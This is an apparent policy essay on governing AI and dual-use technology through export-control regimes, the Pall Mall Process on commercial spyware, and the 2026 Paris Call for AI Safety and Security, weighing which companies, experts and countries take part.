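Companies also operate the controls, but this proves less than industry lobbyists suggest. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare limits on computing to payroll tax, which employers deduct before they pay their staff. Employers don't negotiate the tax rate, and banks screen customers for money laundering under rules they would like to weaken. Companies have a conflict of interest in every rule that costs them money, and Nvidia's calls to the Commerce Department show what can happen when a company has too much access.

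Tax officials already know what a wage is, but BIS needed engineers to help it define a chip's speed. Companies should have a say in whether a rule is clear and whether they can apply it, but much less say in how much danger the public should accept. Officials can reduce the conflict of interest by hearing rival companies and independent experts together and publishing what each asked for. The Chemical Weapons Convention works roughly this way, since companies helped design the inspections but don't carry them out.

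### Who else should be there

A government that takes "industry" to mean the five or ten largest developers, and consults only them, will miss a lot of relevant information. A reasonable test for including someone is whether they know something the others don't, or would bear a burden the others wouldn't notice.

Independent researchers have the necessary knowledge. They found the problem with vulnerability disclosure in the 2015 draft, and no large AI company pays their salaries. But experts overlook things too. In 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Emery-Xu and colleagues credit the meeting with letting research continue under sensible limits, but note that the public had little influence on the rules and that professional disapproval didn't stop a scientist from later creating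 gene-edited babies.

Open-source developers mainly tell governments how burdensome a rule would be. A rule that makes every developer check its users would inconvenience OpenAI, but it would end the project of a volunteer who posts an improved model online. Companies such as Hugging Face, which hosts open models, can speak for some of these developers, but their business interests differ from the developers' own.

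Human rights groups know what happens to the people these technologies are used against. This is clearest with spyware, but it also applies to AI systems that police use to track protesters. Without these groups, a discussion about security is likely to be about the security of states.

Countries without AI companies also have a stake in how AI is governed. A hospital in Sierra Leone may run the same software as one in Boston, and a criminal can use AI to attack either, but trusted-partner programmes give the Boston hospital a much better chance of an early warning. Older treaties partly address this kind of inequality by giving countries without advanced industries a say. The IAEA's board gives 13 of its 35 seats to countries with advanced nuclear technology and fills the other 22 by election, with attention to geography. The OPCW's council has 41 members, with a fixed number from each region,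 including some from the countries with the most advanced chemical industries. Both bodies also help poorer members with peaceful uses of the technology, which gives them a reason to stay.

Including more participants slows the process, as the EU found when more than 1,000 worked on its AI code of practice. But not everyone needs to attend every meeting. Tests of a model's hacking ability have to stay among a few people with security clearances, but a wider group can discuss the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

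### Adding outsiders to the old regimes

Some scholars of export control propose keeping Wassenaar and the other regimes and adding three routines: assessing risks before a technology matures, reviewing existing control-list entries on a fixed schedule, and regularly including companies, researchers and civil society in technical discussions. These changes would need no new treaty, and no member would have to give up its veto.

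Advice from independent experts would improve the drafting of control lists, and would probably have prevented the trouble over intrusion software in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Regular reviews would also catch entries made obsolete by newer technology. The OPCW's scientific advisory board of independent experts is a modest precedent.

The reform wouldn't stop Russia from blocking an entry, however well engineers had drafted it. Participation could be harder in Wassenaar than elsewhere, because some observers think Russia stays partly to gather intelligence. A company that had just found a dangerous ability in its model would be foolish to describe it in front of Russian officials. The reform would probably do more good in the smaller groups that now write the new controls, such as the EU. Its Parliament and member governments already have at least two months to object to each update of the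 list.

### The Pall Mall Process

In 2024, Britain and France started a more open forum on spyware, the Pall Mall Process, where governments discuss the trade in commercial hacking tools with companies, academics and campaigners. It produced a code of practice for states in April 2025, which 27 countries have signed, and guidelines for companies on 11 November 2026.

Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, reports that the organisers' public consultation on the company guidelines received 68 responses, 27 of them from private companies. Many companies already vetted customers and suppliers, but the quality of the checks varied widely.

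The guidelines ask companies to check who their customers are and who owns those customers, build in technical safeguards, monitor use, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. They also cover resellers and investors. Covering resellers matters because a middleman can help a company get around export controls. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) describes an Atlantic Council report which found that the spyware company Quadream set up a reseller in 2017 to promote its product outside Israel and evade the EU's controls. Ten resellers have helped NSO Group sell Pegasus.

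The guidelines are voluntary and carry no penalties. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that 14 of the 43 governments at the conference endorsed them, and that the endorsements came from governments rather than companies. Dnews' *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware* lists the 14, which include the United States, Germany and Japan but not Greece, where Predator caused a scandal, or Israel, the home of NSO Group. Panagiotopoulos reports that the global spyware market has more than 500 entities in over 40 countries.

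Campaigners got some of what they wanted. In *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026), an analyst at the Stimson Center says the talks moved the text from a heavy focus on national security towards a better balance with human rights. Access Now had asked for more transparency and compulsory kill switches, which would let vendors disable tools remotely, but settled for a compromise. The Business and Human Rights Centre wanted binding conditions on government purchases and a right for victims to know they had been targeted.

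Some critics object to the whole exercise. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, thinks it normalizes spyware by setting rules for its use. Others pointed out that Britain and France were trying to limit other countries' access to these tools while promoting their own industries. In *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, Amirfar (2026) wants states to work towards a binding and enforceable framework instead.

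A binding framework would be better if the governments that host the spyware trade would sign it, but most of them haven't endorsed even a voluntary text. Meanwhile, governments can put pressure on spyware companies that they can't put on chatbot companies, because they are the main customers for spyware. Any of the 14 could already refuse to buy from a company that ignores the guidelines. But the process has no common system for countries to report what they have done, so it provides no way to check whether they do.

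### The Paris Call

Two days before the spyware guidelines, President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 participants, in person and by video, to discuss AI. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) mentions national leaders, company executives, researchers, campaigners, the UN and the OECD. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which both states and companies signed. Export-control regimes have never had companies sign alongside states, and a chemical company could not have signed the Chemical Weapons Convention.

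The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories: six states, ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and four civil society bodies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The signatories accept the main premise of continuous interaction, that "no actor, be it a State, a company or an international organization" can manage the risks alone.

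The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of non-sensitive evaluation results, and better sharing of information about serious incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and judging by the nuclear and biological cases, these may be among the more useful parts. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models within their control. They also acknowledged the risk that people will remove safeguards from open-weight models, but took on no specific duty to prevent it.

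The Élysée's copy of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the areas that need immediate results, while the Canadian copy leaves the word out.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, and that it sets no shared limits on risk. It also has no deadlines. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Anthropic had recently released Mythos 5.1 without letting Britain's AISI test it first. Although Anthropic and the British government have both signed the declaration, Anthropic could do the same again under this wording without breaking its promise.

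China, Google and Meta didn't sign the Paris Call. Neither did the United States, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part and his government endorsed the spyware guidelines two days later. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* casts doubt on how much the commitments can achieve without the two leading AI powers. The American absence is less damaging to testing than it looks, because OpenAI and Anthropic already work with CAISI. China's absence is more serious, because no Chinese developer signed independently and the Paris Call gives signatories no channel for warning one about a flaw in a model that anyone can download.
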